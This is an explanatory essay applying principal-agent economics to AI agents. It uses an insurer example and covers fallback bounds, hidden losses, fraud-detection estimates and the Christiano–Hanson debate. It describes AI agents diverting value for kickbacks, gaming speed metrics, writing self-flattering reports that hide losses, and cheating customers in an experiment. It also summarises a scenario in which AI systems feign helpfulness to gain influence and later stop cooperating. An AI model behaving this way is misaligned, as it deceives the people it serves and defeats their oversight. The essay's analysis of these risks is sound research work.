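# Hidden agency loss and the limits of fallback-based bounds

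## What is agency loss, and how is a fallback meant to limit it?

Economists call a party that delegates work and lives with the results the principal, and the party that does the work the agent. Shareholders are the principals of the managers who run their company, a landlord is the principal of a letting agent, and a firm that gives its customers' complaints to an AI system is the principal of that system. Agency loss is the gap between what the principal would get from a perfectly faithful agent and what it actually gets. The principal can often see part of this gap. Hidden agency loss is the part that does not show in anything the principal observes.

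An organization that delegates work to AI agents (AI systems that act over many steps with little supervision) can usually get the work done another way, by going back to people or older software and accepting the results. This alternative is its fallback, which economists call an outside option. The fallback seems to limit how much the organization can lose by using agents, because it would drop them if it were losing too much. This claim is the fallback bound, and it rests on fairly standard economics.

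### Where the loss comes from

In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) define an agency relationship as a contract under which one party engages another to perform a service and gives them some authority to make decisions. That authority causes the trouble. If the sole owner of a firm also runs it, each dollar of the firm's money she spends on a nicer office makes her a dollar poorer. If she sells 5 percent of the shares and stays on as manager, the same dollar costs her only 95 cents, so she will spend a bit more on the office. Jensen and Meckling suspect that the larger loss comes from work she no longer troubles to do, such as looking for profitable new ventures. This loss is also harder for shareholders to detect, since they can inspect the office but can't see a venture she never looked for.

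Economists call it hidden action when the principal cannot observe what the agent does or fails to do. (In the related case of hidden information, the agent knows something from the start that the principal does not, as when someone sells a used car with a bad gearbox.) *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives a numerical example in which a miner digs for gold. A good find is worth 2,000 to the employer and a poor one 500. The chance of a good find is two-thirds if the miner digs hard and one-third if the miner slacks. The employer sees the gold but not the digging, and a poor find is weak evidence of slacking because hard digging also produces one a third of the time. On a flat wage, which is zero because this miner has no other options, the miner slacks and the employer can expect 1,000. A bonus of 100 for a good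 find is enough to make the miner dig hard, and it raises the employer's expected profit to about 1,433. If the miner dug hard without a bonus, the employer could expect 1,500. The agency loss is therefore 500 under the flat wage and about 67 under the bonus, where it consists entirely of the bonus's expected cost.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, think that AI systems fit this picture up to a point. Economists describe people as pursuing objectives with the actions and information available to them, and developers build AI agents to do the same. A developer who specifies a reward for an AI system is in much the same position as someone drafting a contract. Neither can write down every contingency, so the developer can't be sure what the agent will end up optimizing. But Hadfield and Koh also note that most people dislike work, while developers can, at least in principle,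 build an AI agent that has no reason to shirk. The slacking miner is therefore a slightly misleading model for AI. A more natural worry is an agent that works tirelessly at something a little different from what the principal wanted.

The principal may have a hard time noticing agency loss. Rauba and colleagues list some reasons: each agent works from its own context window (the limited text a model can take in at once), which its supervisor does not automatically see; nobody can tell how a model will behave from its parameters; and an agent's later explanation may leave out much of the reasoning behind its decision. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, draws on the economics and the common law of agency to argue that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work less well on agents whose decisions nobody can interpret and which act at great speed and scale.

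Jensen and Meckling split the cost of an agency relationship into the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on bonding, and a residual loss. They count budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules as monitoring, along with watching the agent. Bonding is what the agent spends to reassure the principal, for example by paying an outside accountant to audit the books or by guaranteeing compensation if something goes wrong. The residual loss is what the principal still loses because, despite monitoring and bonding, the agent's decisions differ from the ones that would have served the principal best. Spending on monitoring and bonding leaves records, but the residual loss is not a payment and leaves none, so a hidden loss would most likely be found there.

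A residual loss above zero does not mean that the principal made a mistake. Jensen and Meckling compare that inference to calling the world inefficient because iron ore is not free. The principal could not have had perfect obedience at no cost. An owner takes on agency costs only if the benefits outweigh them, and the fallback bound is based on this point.

### An insurer and its claims agents

For example, an insurer might hand its claims to AI agents, which read the policyholder's account, look at the photographs and the repair estimate, decide what the policy covers, and pay. Perfectly faithful agents would be worth V = 100 a month to the insurer, in arbitrary units, after the cost of running them and of routine supervision. The insurer could instead go back to human claims handlers, who would yield F = 70 a month. Going back has a one-time switching cost for recruiting, training, and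 setting up desks and software again. Spread over the months the insurer plans for, this cost comes to K = 5 a month.

Real agents fall short of 100. They might send damaged cars to a repair chain that pays a commission to the company that built the agents. Taking value for other ends like this is called diversion. Agents scored on how fast they close claims might also learn to overpay small claims that no one will dispute. This is distortion, where work is aimed at the wrong result, and it can happen without anyone benefiting. Either problem can also start near zero and grow a little each month, which is called drift.

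Write L for the monthly loss from all of this. The insurer receives V − L if it keeps the agents and F − K if it leaves. A fully informed insurer keeps them as long as

V − L ≥ F − K, which is the same as L ≤ V − F + K = 100 − 70 + 5 = 35.

This is the principal's participation condition, which determines whether it is willing to stay in the arrangement. Textbooks more often write one for the agent, who also has to prefer the job to the alternatives. The 35 is the tolerated loss, the largest loss at which an insurer that knew everything would still keep the agents. With a loss of 20, it receives 80, more than the 65 it would get from its fallback. With a loss of 35, it receives 65 either way, and with a loss of 40, it should leave.

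The switching cost raises the tolerated loss, so it makes sense for an insurer that loses 32 a month to keep agents that it would have been wrong to take on. The tolerated loss also grows as the agents get better. If V rose to 150 while human handlers still yielded 70, a fully informed insurer would tolerate a loss of up to 85.

The fallback may do nothing about a loss smaller than 35, judging by a result from bargaining theory. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argued that an outside option doesn't affect a deal unless the bargainer would otherwise leave. Suppose that two equally patient people have to agree on how to split 100, and that one of them could walk away with a sure 30. In their analysis she gets 50, just as she would without the option, because no one believes that she would give up 50 for 30. If the option were worth 60, she would get exactly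 60. They rejected as naive a common method that gives her the 30 first and then half of the remaining 70, for a total of 65. Their experiment supported their prediction, but later evidence is more mixed. In a broader experiment, Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, found that the data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, although behavior still tended to shift in the predicted direction. There are also theoretical exceptions. Watson (2020), in *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options*, constructs a case in which only one side can leave, and leaving would give the two sides together almost as much as a deal would. The side that can leave may then do worse than if it had no such option, though it never receives less than the option is worth in any of Watson's equilibria.

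The fallback bound needs only that floor, so it can apply to the insurer without any bargaining. The insurer's fallback, worth 65 after the switching cost, sets a minimum on what the insurer receives but does not push the loss toward zero. An insurer that loses 10 a month loses 10 whether its human handlers would have yielded 70 or 40. Even if the bound holds perfectly, it only limits how large the loss can be. Keeping the loss at 5 rather than 30 requires other means, such as better monitoring or a better agent.

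### The argument and its four premises

The fallback bound for the insurer is the claim that the agency loss cannot stay above 35 a month, because the insurer would otherwise leave. This claim depends on four premises about the insurer, each of which an observation could disprove.

1. The insurer knows what it receives. An audit, meaning a costly check of selected work against evidence that the agent did not produce, could falsify this. Say the monthly accounts put the agents' work at 95. Experienced adjusters then reopen a few hundred claims at random, working from garage invoices and phone calls to policyholders, and arrive at something closer to 60. In that case the insurer did not know.

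2. It knows what the fallback is worth. The planners have 70 in their spreadsheet. Someone could give a random batch of this month's claims to human handlers and scale up the result. If it came out at 50, or for that matter at 85, the premise would be false.

3. It can still leave when it learns of a loss. Here what counts is the exit option, the practical ability to go back to the fallback, which can shrink with time. The telling observation would be an attempt to return that fails or costs far more than planned: the insurer advertises for claims handlers and half a year later has filled a third of the desks, or the switching cost turns out to be 40 a month instead of 5. The relevant date is the one on which the insurer learns of the loss, and that may be long after the loss began. The time between the start of a loss and the moment when the principal has good evidence of it is the detection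 lag.

4. It acts on what it learns. A paper trail would settle this one. If the board received good evidence in March that the agents were costing 45 a month, could have left, and still had the same agents on the same terms in December, the insurer did not act.

If all four hold, the conclusion follows. Suppose the agents keep costing the insurer 45 a month, leaving it with 55. The insurer knows this, and it knows that human handlers would leave it with 65 after the switching cost. Since it can go back to them, it either does so or uses that possibility to get the agents fixed. Either way, the loss of 45 does not last. The same reasoning applies to any monthly loss above 35.

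The bound applies only to a loss that lasts. Losses can exceed 35 in a single terrible month or in any month of the detection lag.

Part of the argument's appeal is that it requires little knowledge of the agents, which matters to anyone who finds the inner workings of AI systems hopelessly obscure. The insurer only has to compare two numbers and be able to act on the comparison. It does not have to know how the agents work, what they are optimizing, or whether their explanations are honest.

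The argument also matches ordinary experience. Jensen and Meckling expected an agent's departure from the ideal to be fairly small where the job takes little knowledge specific to the firm, performance is easy to judge, and finding a replacement costs little. Many everyday arrangements meet these conditions, such as a household paying a local teenager to mow the lawn. After the teenager's pay, a well-cut lawn is worth 20 a week to the household. Mowing it themselves is worth 14, once they count the lost Saturday morning, and stopping the arrangement costs nothing, so they tolerate a loss of up to 6. They can see the grass from the kitchen, and they know what mowing it is like because they did it until last summer. They still have the mower, have signed no contract, and dislike long grass enough to act. If the teenager skips the strip behind the shed, a loss of 2, they probably let it go.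 If half the lawn goes uncut, a loss of 10, they mow it themselves the following weekend, so they bear that loss only once.

People have seen the bound hold many times with gardeners, cleaners and taxi drivers, so it is natural to extend it to AI. Carlier and Davidson do so in passing in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, writing that if nobody could hold AI systems to their contracts, "people will promptly realise and stop using AIs". One reader commented that this was plausible but debatable, and that it seemed to assume part of what was in question. The reader wanted more argument even for the claim that people were likely to realize, let alone promptly. Whether agency theory also gives reason to expect only modest losses from AI, as Hanson argues in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, is a separate dispute.

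## How much can be lost when the losses are hidden?

The insurer in the running example decides whether to keep its AI agents by comparing its estimate of what they deliver with its estimate of what human claims handlers would deliver instead. The tolerated loss of 35 a month was based on both estimates being right. If either is wrong, the insurer can lose more than 35 every month and still see no reason to drop the agents.

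### The corrected bound

The agents really deliver V − L, where V = 100 is the value of perfectly faithful agents and L is the loss. Suppose the monthly reports put this too high by an amount a, perhaps because the agents write the case notes behind them. Suppose also that the planners put the fallback too low by an amount b, perhaps because nobody at the firm has handled a claim in years. The insurer then believes that it receives V − L + a, and that leaving would bring it F − b − K, where F = 70 is the true value of the fallback and K = 5 is the switching cost. It stays as long as

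V − L + a ≥ F − b − K, which is the same as L ≤ (V − F) + K + a + b.

Without the errors, the right-hand side is 35, as before, and each unit of a or b raises it by one. With a = 20 and b = 10, the loss can reach 65 a month.

| At a loss of 65 a month | True | Believed |
|---|---|---|
| Value the agents deliver | 35 | 55 |
| Value of the fallback | 70 | 60 |
| Fallback after the switching cost | 65 | 55 |
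| Gain from leaving | 30 | 0 |

The insurer nets 35, when the fallback would have given it 70, or 65 after the cost of going back. By its own figures, it would get 55 either way. This can happen even with a diligent board that is free to return to the fallback and would do so if it expected to gain. The board knows that something is wrong, since the reports show the agents falling 45 short of the ideal. But 45 is exactly the loss a firm should tolerate if its fallback is worth 60 and going back costs 5, and the other 20 that the insurer is losing doesn't show up anywhere.

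Only the sum of the two errors matters. An insurer that has accurate reports but undervalues its fallback by 30 is as exposed as one that values its fallback correctly but has reports that are 30 too high. Perfect auditing of the agents' work would lower the ceiling from 65 to 45, not to 35, because it wouldn't correct the insurer's estimate of its fallback. A mistake about the switching cost has the same effect as b. If the insurer thinks going back costs 15 a month when it really costs 5, it will tolerate another 10 in losses.

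The 65 is an upper limit on the loss, and the actual loss may be smaller. Suppose the agents cost the insurer 20 a month and the reports miss all of it. The insurer thinks it receives 100 but actually receives 80. It is still right to stay, because leaving would bring 65. With a = 20 and b = 10, staying is a mistake only when the loss is between 35 and 65.

The planners can also overvalue the fallback. Suppose they think human handlers would yield 85. If the reports are accurate, the insurer now tolerates a loss of only 20. At a loss of 25 it leaves, giving up 75 a month for an expected 80, and gets 65. Overvaluing the fallback reduces how much the insurer can lose to the agents, because it leaves sooner, but the insurer then gets less than it expected and, in this case, less than if it had stayed.

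If the reports also overstate the agents' work by 15 while the planners overvalue the fallback by 15, the errors cancel and the insurer leaves at the correct threshold of 35. At a loss of 40, it goes back to human handlers and gains 5 a month, because it receives 65 instead of the 60 the agents were delivering. But the old reports showed 75, so if the new ones are accurate, the board sees a drop of 10 and may well conclude that the insurer should never have left.

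### When the reports miss the loss itself

A fixed overstatement of 20 is a convenient assumption, and probably too kind. Suppose that the agents steer cars to an expensive repair chain and the accounts book the extra cost as ordinary claims expense. Each unit lost this way lowers what the insurer gets, and it also widens the gap between the reports and the truth by one unit. Now split the loss into a visible part S and a hidden part H, and let H be the whole of the overstatement, so that a = H. The condition for staying becomes

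The H terms cancel in V − S − H + H ≥ F − b − K, so the inequality is equivalent to S ≤ (V − F) + K + b.

The bound no longer includes the hidden loss H, so the insurer's fallback does not limit it. With b = 10, the insurer will tolerate a visible loss S of up to 45. If S is 10 and H is 150, the reports show a contribution of 90, but the agents' true contribution is −60.

The limit on H comes from the money and authority that the insurer has given the agents. If 400 a month passes through the claims account and the agents have access to nothing else, they can't misdirect more than 400 a month. If they may also settle lawsuits and sign supply contracts, the ceiling is higher, even though the value of the fallback hasn't changed. So an insurer that wants to know its worst case should look at its payment limits and signing rules, since it can't infer much from the cost of human claims handlers.

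Most real cases presumably lie somewhere in between, with reports that miss part of each loss. If they miss a share h of it and the insurer values its fallback correctly, then a = hL and the ceiling is

L ≤ 35 / (1 − h).

The ceiling on losses is 70 a month when reports miss half of every loss, and 350 when they miss 90 percent. Better reporting therefore lowers the ceiling most when reports miss the most. Cutting the missed share from 90 to 80 percent halves the ceiling to 175, while cutting it from 20 to 10 percent only lowers it from about 44 to 39.

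A loss may also grow because nobody notices it. Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou (2023), in *Fraud Power Laws*, model a slippery slope on which fraud grows steeply as long as the monitor keeps missing it, so a few frauds become enormous. They also find that overlooking small frauds can prevent large ones, provided the punishment scheme is steep enough. That finding depends on a manager who fears punishment, so it may not carry over to AI agents. The slippery slope might carry over, for instance if the insurer keeps training its agents on their own uncorrected decisions.

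### Losses found late and losses never found

Some hidden losses are eventually discovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) gives the example of the Japanese company Olympus, which hid a loss of $730 million from 1990 for 20 years behind accounting tricks and bad acquisitions. Hiding the loss was also expensive, since the acquisitions alone cost $300 million.

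If the insurer loses 65 a month for 18 months and then finds out, it ends up 30 a month worse off than if it had left, or 540 in total. That total stops growing when the insurer leaves, and the insurer also learns how inaccurate its reports were. A loss that nobody ever discovers can continue for as long as the arrangement does, without the insurer learning that its reports are wrong.

Economists have studied markets where buyers are always in this position. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, distinguish search goods such as clothes, which people inspect before buying, from experience goods such as wine, which they can judge after drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, such as repair services. The seller of a credence good knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and the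 buyer may be unable to judge the purchase even afterwards.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) reduces the problem to four cases. A car needs either a minor repair or a major one, and the mechanic does one or the other. The major repair fixes any fault and the minor repair fixes only a minor fault, so the car runs again in three of the four cases. The customer discovers that he was mistreated only if the car needed the major repair and got the minor one (undertreatment). If the mechanic replaces an engine that only needed oil (overtreatment), the car works and the customer is satisfied. He is just as satisfied if the mechanic fixes a minor fault with the minor repair but bills him for the major one (overcharging).

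Claims handling works in much the same way. The insurer learns when its agents underpay policyholders because those policyholders complain, but an overpaid policyholder is happy and the file closes. The insurer's complaint statistics can therefore look excellent even if the agents overpay half of all claims.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer do find conditions under which the market keeps experts honest. One version requires that customers are all alike, stay with the expert after her diagnosis, and can verify which repair she did. Competition then leads experts to charge the same margin on both repairs, so they gain nothing from a false diagnosis. Customers who know the costs can check the margins against the price list. A commission from a repair chain would undo this, because one decision would then pay better than another and the insurer would have no price list that showed the difference.

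Undiscovered losses in such markets are hard to measure, but comparing groups can sometimes reveal them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study that found a difference no single patient could have noticed. The average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

A fallback doesn't seem to help much here, even when its value is certain. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had copies of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, play both experts and customers. A solved problem was worth 10 to a customer, and staying away guaranteed 1.6. In theory, self-interested experts in an unregulated market always provide the cheap treatment and charge 3 for it. That solves half the problems and leaves the customer with 2 on average, which is more than 1.6 but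 less than the 5 from honest treatment at competitive prices. In a single-round game, most of the AI customers stayed away unless experts had to solve the problem or were instructed to care about overall welfare. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers entered the market. The customers looked at how low the prices were, not at what the margins implied about the experts' motives, and the experts kept cheating unless instructed to care about others.

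Human customers may be warier. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, found that people were generally less willing to approach AI experts than human ones when the expert was not liable for the result. The exception was AI experts that had data from earlier human games and whose customers could verify the treatment. These experts set more sensible prices, attracted more people, and then undertreated them on a large scale.

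### How much corporate fraud stays hidden?

We have no good estimate of how much of the loss caused by AI agents stays hidden, but we do have one for corporate fraud. Undetected frauds can't be counted directly, so Dyck and colleagues looked for a period when most of them would have been exposed. In 2001, Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. It collapsed after the scandal over its client Enron, and its other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the books carefully. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also looking for similar frauds.

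Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted frauds that had started before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than anyone else, and if the extra scrutiny exposed everything they had done, then

share of fraud normally detected = rate of exposure at other companies ÷ rate of exposure at former Andersen clients.

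Dyck and colleagues estimated the share of frauds that normally come to light at 0.29 using frauds revealed by auditors, and at 0.34 using corrections of past accounts, excluding clerical errors. Their best estimate combines the two at 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45, so about two frauds in three normally stay hidden. In an average year, about 3.4 percent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came out. Dividing by 0.33 gives an estimated 10 percent (7 to 14) committing fraud, whether or not it came out. Dyck and colleagues put the cost at 1.6 percent of the value of all shares each year, or $830 billion in 2021, though they took the cost of each fraud from earlier studies.

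Shareholders have about the best exit option of any principal, since they can sell on any trading day at almost no cost. That option can't have protected them much against these frauds, because they were judging the shares by misleading accounts.

The estimate depends on Andersen's clients having been ordinary companies, and the evidence for that is fairly good. They looked no worse than other firms on eight measures of misconduct for 1998 to 2000, and from 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had presumably faded, the difference in how often fraud was exposed was no longer statistically significant. If the scrutiny missed some frauds, the true share detected is lower than a third. The small number of cases is more worrying, because auditors exposed only 21 of the frauds, and the estimate based on those rises from 0.29 to 0.59 when communication and transport companies are left out. The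 estimate based on corrected accounts uses 168 cases and barely changes.

Critics have also questioned what counts as fraud. In a *Fortune* article by Ivanova (2023) about the estimate, the former SEC commissioner Joseph Grundfest objects that the figures include honest mistakes and differences of opinion about accounting. Zingales replies that most cases end in a settlement, so no court establishes intent. *Proxies and Databases in Financial Misconduct Research* (2017) adds that most events in the standard databases have nothing to do with financial fraud, and that researchers rely on their own judgment to exclude them. The objection about honest mistakes matters less for the insurer than it would in court, because an innocent overpayment costs as much as a fraudulent one. Differences of opinion could still distort the estimate, because a nervous new auditor may correct accounts that were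 defensible, which would make normal detection look worse than it is.

The estimate has moved over time, too. In a draft with the same title, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014) had only a quarter of frauds detected and one large company in seven engaged in fraud. Other methods mostly give lower detection rates than a third:

- Zakolyukina (2018), in *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?*, estimates a 14 percent chance of detection over five years for a chief executive who misstates earnings.
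- Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues (2020), in *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation*, estimate that regulators eventually punish 3.5 percent of the firms that start misrepresenting their finances.
- Celentano, Choi and Coyle (2026), in *Consequences of Misreporting*, estimate that a firm which misreported continuously would face detection about once every 48 years.

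These estimates don't all measure the same thing, since a fraud can be exposed without a regulator punishing it. They also rely on statistical models, whereas Dyck and colleagues used a natural experiment. But Soltes (2019), in *The Frequency of Corporate Misconduct*, used confidential company records and also found that public enforcement figures greatly understate serious misconduct.

If the insurer's reports missed two-thirds of every loss, the formula above would give a ceiling of 105 a month, slightly more than perfectly faithful agents would be worth. This is only a rough estimate, because two-thirds of frauds may not account for two-thirds of the money lost. Listed companies are also watched by outside auditors, short sellers and the financial press, while an insurer's claims agents may not be watched by anyone comparable.

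## Would a principal who expects hidden losses still be caught out?

So far the insurer has taken its reports at face value. A more sensible insurer would assume that agents write case notes that make themselves look good, and would deduct something to correct for this. If the reports usually run 20 too high, it can subtract 20 without knowing which claims went wrong. A principal can therefore allow for a loss without seeing it, which is probably the best objection to the idea that hidden losses escape the fallback bound.

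### Allowing for the loss in advance

Take V = 100 and F = 70 again, and ignore the switching cost, so that the tolerated loss is 30. Suppose the insurer can't observe its loss at all. It correctly believes that there is a 10 percent chance that the agents cost it 80 a month, and a 90 percent chance that they cost it 10. Its expected loss is

0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 10 = 17.

The insurer knows the odds of the bad case and still expects 83 from the agents, compared with 70 from human handlers, so it is right to delegate. In the bad case it nets only 20 but keeps delegating, because it can't tell the bad case from the good one.

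Economists say that such a principal has rational expectations. It can be wrong in any one case, but its errors aren't biased in a direction it could have predicted. In the corrected bound, the two errors a and b then average to zero, so the expected loss stays within the original limit of V − F + K.

An average loss of 30 a month still allows very large losses. If losses can't be negative, the chance of losing x or more a month is at most 30/x (Markov's inequality). The insurer could therefore knowingly accept a 10 percent chance of losing 300 a month, or a 1 percent chance of losing 3,000, provided it lost nothing otherwise and its agents had enough authority to lose that much.

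The average is also over possible outcomes, not over insurers. If a hundred insurers use unrelated agents, about ten will face the bad case, and the group will do better than it would with human handlers. But if all hundred use the same model, they may all lose 80 at once.

I would put most weight on a different weakness, which is that the 10 percent has to be right.

The insurer should go back to human handlers if the chance of the bad case is above two in seven, or about 29 percent. With an ordinary loss, it could estimate that chance by counting how often the bad case comes up. Here the loss shows up in neither case, so the insurer has nothing to count even after years of experience, and the 10 percent figure has to come from somewhere else.

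### Contracts for an agent that can hide cash

Economists have worked out what a principal with correct beliefs can do about a loss that it can't see. DeMarzo and Sannikov (2006), in *Optimal Security Design and Dynamic Capital Structure in a Continuous-Time Agency Model*, build on a model by DeMarzo and Fishman in which cash arrives period by period. A manager runs a project for investors. Everyone knows how much cash the project brings in on average and how much the amount varies, but only the manager sees the actual cash. She reports a figure and hands over that amount. If she pockets a dollar, she keeps a share λ of it and spends the rest on concealment. She can also slack, and the contract that deals with this is the same. When she hands over little cash, investors can't tell theft from bad luck.

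The best contract depends on a running total W, the value of everything the manager can still expect from the arrangement. Between payments,

change in W = interest on W + λ × (reported cash − expected cash).

With λ = 0.6, a manager who hides 100 gains 60 now but loses 60 of her future pay, so she is no better off. She gets no pay until W reaches an upper limit. The investors end the project if W ever falls to R, the amount she could get elsewhere, and delaying her pay helps keep W above R.

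Under this contract the manager never steals. The investors still lose something, mainly because a run of bad luck sometimes ends a good project run by an honest manager. If the project's cash flow is volatile enough, they won't fund it at all, even when it is worthwhile. Unlike investors in models of costly verification, they never inspect the books.

An AI agent may not respond to deferred pay or the threat of termination. It draws no wage and may have no use for one. Carlier and Davidson suggest that another resource, such as computing power, could replace the wage, but that requires an agent that wants computing power and expects to be around to use it. The insurer can always switch its agents off, which stops a loss once the insurer knows about it, but the threat doesn't deter agents that overpay small claims merely because their training rewarded speed. The company that sells the agents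 does want money, so the insurer could hold back part of the company's fee if it had a trustworthy figure to tie the fee to.

Such a figure is harder to find for the insurer than for the investors. The manager has to hand over whatever cash she reports, so exaggerating costs her money. But the insurer's agents can report savings of 100 even if no cash has come in, and a contract that paid them per dollar reported would reward them for it.

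### Do agency models show that losses will be modest?

Economists and AI researchers have argued over how far models like this one apply to AI. The exchange began with *What failure looks like* (Christiano 2019), which describes a catastrophe without a sudden takeover. In it, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, observes that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as getting Bob to vote for Alice, but badly for helping Bob work out whether he should. He argues that machine learning widens this gap. He predicts that people will give AI systems measurable stand-ins for what they want, and that over time these will diverge from what people want. Police forces will reduce complaints by suppressing them, and advisers will manipulate investors into thinking they've had an impact.

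In Christiano's scenario, people notice such problems and fix them for a while. Eventually, fixing them becomes too complicated for human reasoning and comes to depend on trial and error toward measurable goals. Christiano thinks there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for a while. In the second half of the scenario, some AI systems seek influence and look helpful because that is a good way to get it. They stop cooperating once humans could no longer recover from a widespread failure.

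The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this would take agency failures far larger than any he knew of in the literature. He finds it plausible that losses grow roughly in step with the value of the work. If the insurer's agents became twice as valuable, at 200, and the loss doubled from 20 to 40, the insurer would get 160 instead of 80. Economists have found that agency gets harder when actions are hidden, results are noisy, or agents are difficult to replace or can easily coordinate. They have not found that it gets harder when agents are smarter. Their models usually assume agents who reason perfectly, and Hanson says that this typically results in "limited and modest agency rents and failures". (Agency rents are what agents earn beyond what it takes to hire them.)

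Hanson also imagines a twelve-year-old monarch who needs someone to manage the kingdom, and doubts that the child would be worse off with an abler adviser. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector took the throne as Richard III. But adult rulers have lost their thrones to advisers too, so we would need to know whether child rulers lose theirs this way more often.

Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous agency rents, and he said it didn't. In his scenario, AI systems could earn ordinary rents and slowly build up influence, and the main loss would come later, outside any agency relationship. Carlier and Davidson also considered accidents, in which an AI system does something harmful that nobody had thought of. They argue that existing models are of little help here, because nearly all assume the principal knows every action available to the agent.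 They searched for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, asked several contract theorists, and found two.

DeMarzo and Sannikov's model illustrates this assumption. Its investors know that the manager can skim cash or slack, and exactly what share of the skimmed cash she keeps. An insurer that knew its agents might favor a certain repair chain could write a rule about repair chains. A simpler reason such models don't produce disasters is that the principal turns down any contract that she expects to leave her worse off than her outside option. The models therefore assume the fallback bound, at least on average, so they can't be evidence for it.

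Most agency models also assume that someone enforces the contracts. Carlier and Davidson thought this mattered less because they expected people to drop AIs promptly if enforcement failed, so if people are using AIs, the contracts presumably work. The commenter who doubted this granted that trial and error gives some reason to believe it, but the doubt seems right to me for hidden losses.

 If a failure is invisible, continued use is no sign that things are going well.

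Hanson replied in the comments that he had not called the literature strong evidence against Christiano, and had only put the burden of argument on those who think AI is radically different. He also argued that real principals are unaware of many things, and that economists built their models to explain real principals. If models without unawareness failed to explain a big share of real agency problems, economists would have had good reason to add it. He concluded that critics should either argue that unawareness about AI differs in type or scale, or show that modeling it teaches us something.

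Carlier and Davidson's side replied that economists they had consulted expected to learn little from such models, because the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. In one of the few that exist, an employer doesn't know that a worker can raise short-run performance at the expense of later profits. The worker does so, and the employer suffers. Hanson countered that the conclusions of supply and demand models follow about as directly, yet those models are still useful. Carlier and Davidson's side conceded that the catastrophic accident scenario needs unawareness on a very different scale from ordinary human cases, and that this counts somewhat against it. But they added that a sudden and massive gap in intelligence would produce unawareness on that scale.

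Hanson is right that firms manage despite much ignorance. But his argument assumes that economists notice when their models miss large losses, and losses hidden from principals are hard for economists to find too. Dyck and colleagues needed the collapse of a major auditor to estimate how much fraud stays hidden. For the insurer, it matters a lot how long its ignorance lasts.

### Why experience may not correct the beliefs

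Suppose that the insurer's reports are accurate and show the agents delivering 60 a month. Human handlers would deliver 70. Going back costs 300, which is the familiar 5 a month over 60 months, so leaving would gain the insurer 10 × 60 − 300 = 300. But the insurer doesn't know about the 70. It thinks that human handlers would yield either 70 or 40, and after a bad final year with them it puts the chance of 70 at 40 percent. A month of trying would settle the question, and if the answer were 40, the insurer would bring the agents back after losing 20. The expected gain from trying is

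0.4 × 600 − 0.6 × 20 − 300 = −72.

The insurer therefore stays with its AI agents. It learns nothing about human handlers from running them, so next month it repeats the calculation with the same numbers, and it can go on doing this indefinitely.

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, analyzed a seller with this kind of problem. A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers whose payouts are unknown, so each pull yields both money and information. A seller testing prices is in a similar position and may sensibly settle on the wrong price without ever finding out. Francetich and Kreps (2023) note in *Choosing a Good Toolkit II* that, in the standard version, a chooser who discounts future rewards always has some chance of making this mistake. Groups may not do better. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), individuals are reluctant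 to experiment for others' benefit, and the whole group may give up on the better option. Insurers could likewise all wait for a competitor to rehire its claims handlers first.

None of this refutes the rational-expectations objection. If 40 percent is a fair reading of the evidence, six in ten insurers in this position are right to stay, and the bound holds on average. The bandit argument shows only that the other four may not correct their mistake with time.

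The objection fails more seriously when the principal's model of the world excludes the truth. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give the example of a monopolist who believes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises. If the true relationship is curved, no straight line is right. The monopolist fits the best line to sales at the prices it has charged, then charges whatever price looks best on that line, which produces more data of the same kind. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behavior settles down, the action is the best one given the belief, and the belief is the closest fit that the mistaken model allows. (They measure fit by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) Unlike Rothschild's seller, who stays wrong because he stops experimenting, this monopolist can keep experimenting and still be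 wrong.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, apply the idea to the adoption of AI. For the insurer, it would work like this:

1. The insurer believes that whoever is better at hard claims is also better at easy ones, which is roughly true of people.
2. It sees the AI agents beat human handlers on disputed injury claims and concludes that they have more ability.
3. It therefore gives them the windscreen claims too, although people are better at those.
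4. The windscreen results are disappointing, and the insurer lowers its estimate of the agents' ability. But a single measure of ability can't put the agents ahead on one kind of claim and behind on the other. The best fit still has them ahead on both, so they keep both.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with math problems. Humans solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while ChatGPT 3.5 solved 66 percent of both. Participants made 60 choices between a human and the AI and saw the result of each. At the end, 34 percent of those who had dealt with a humanlike AI gave it both kinds of problem, and 55 percent divided the work correctly. Among those who had dealt with a plain "black box", the figures were 15 and 73 percent. Most people learned, but they had quick and truthful feedback, which the insurer may not have. The same mistake can also make a principal too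 cautious. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model of AI that improves over time, principals adopt it too late and then use it for too much.

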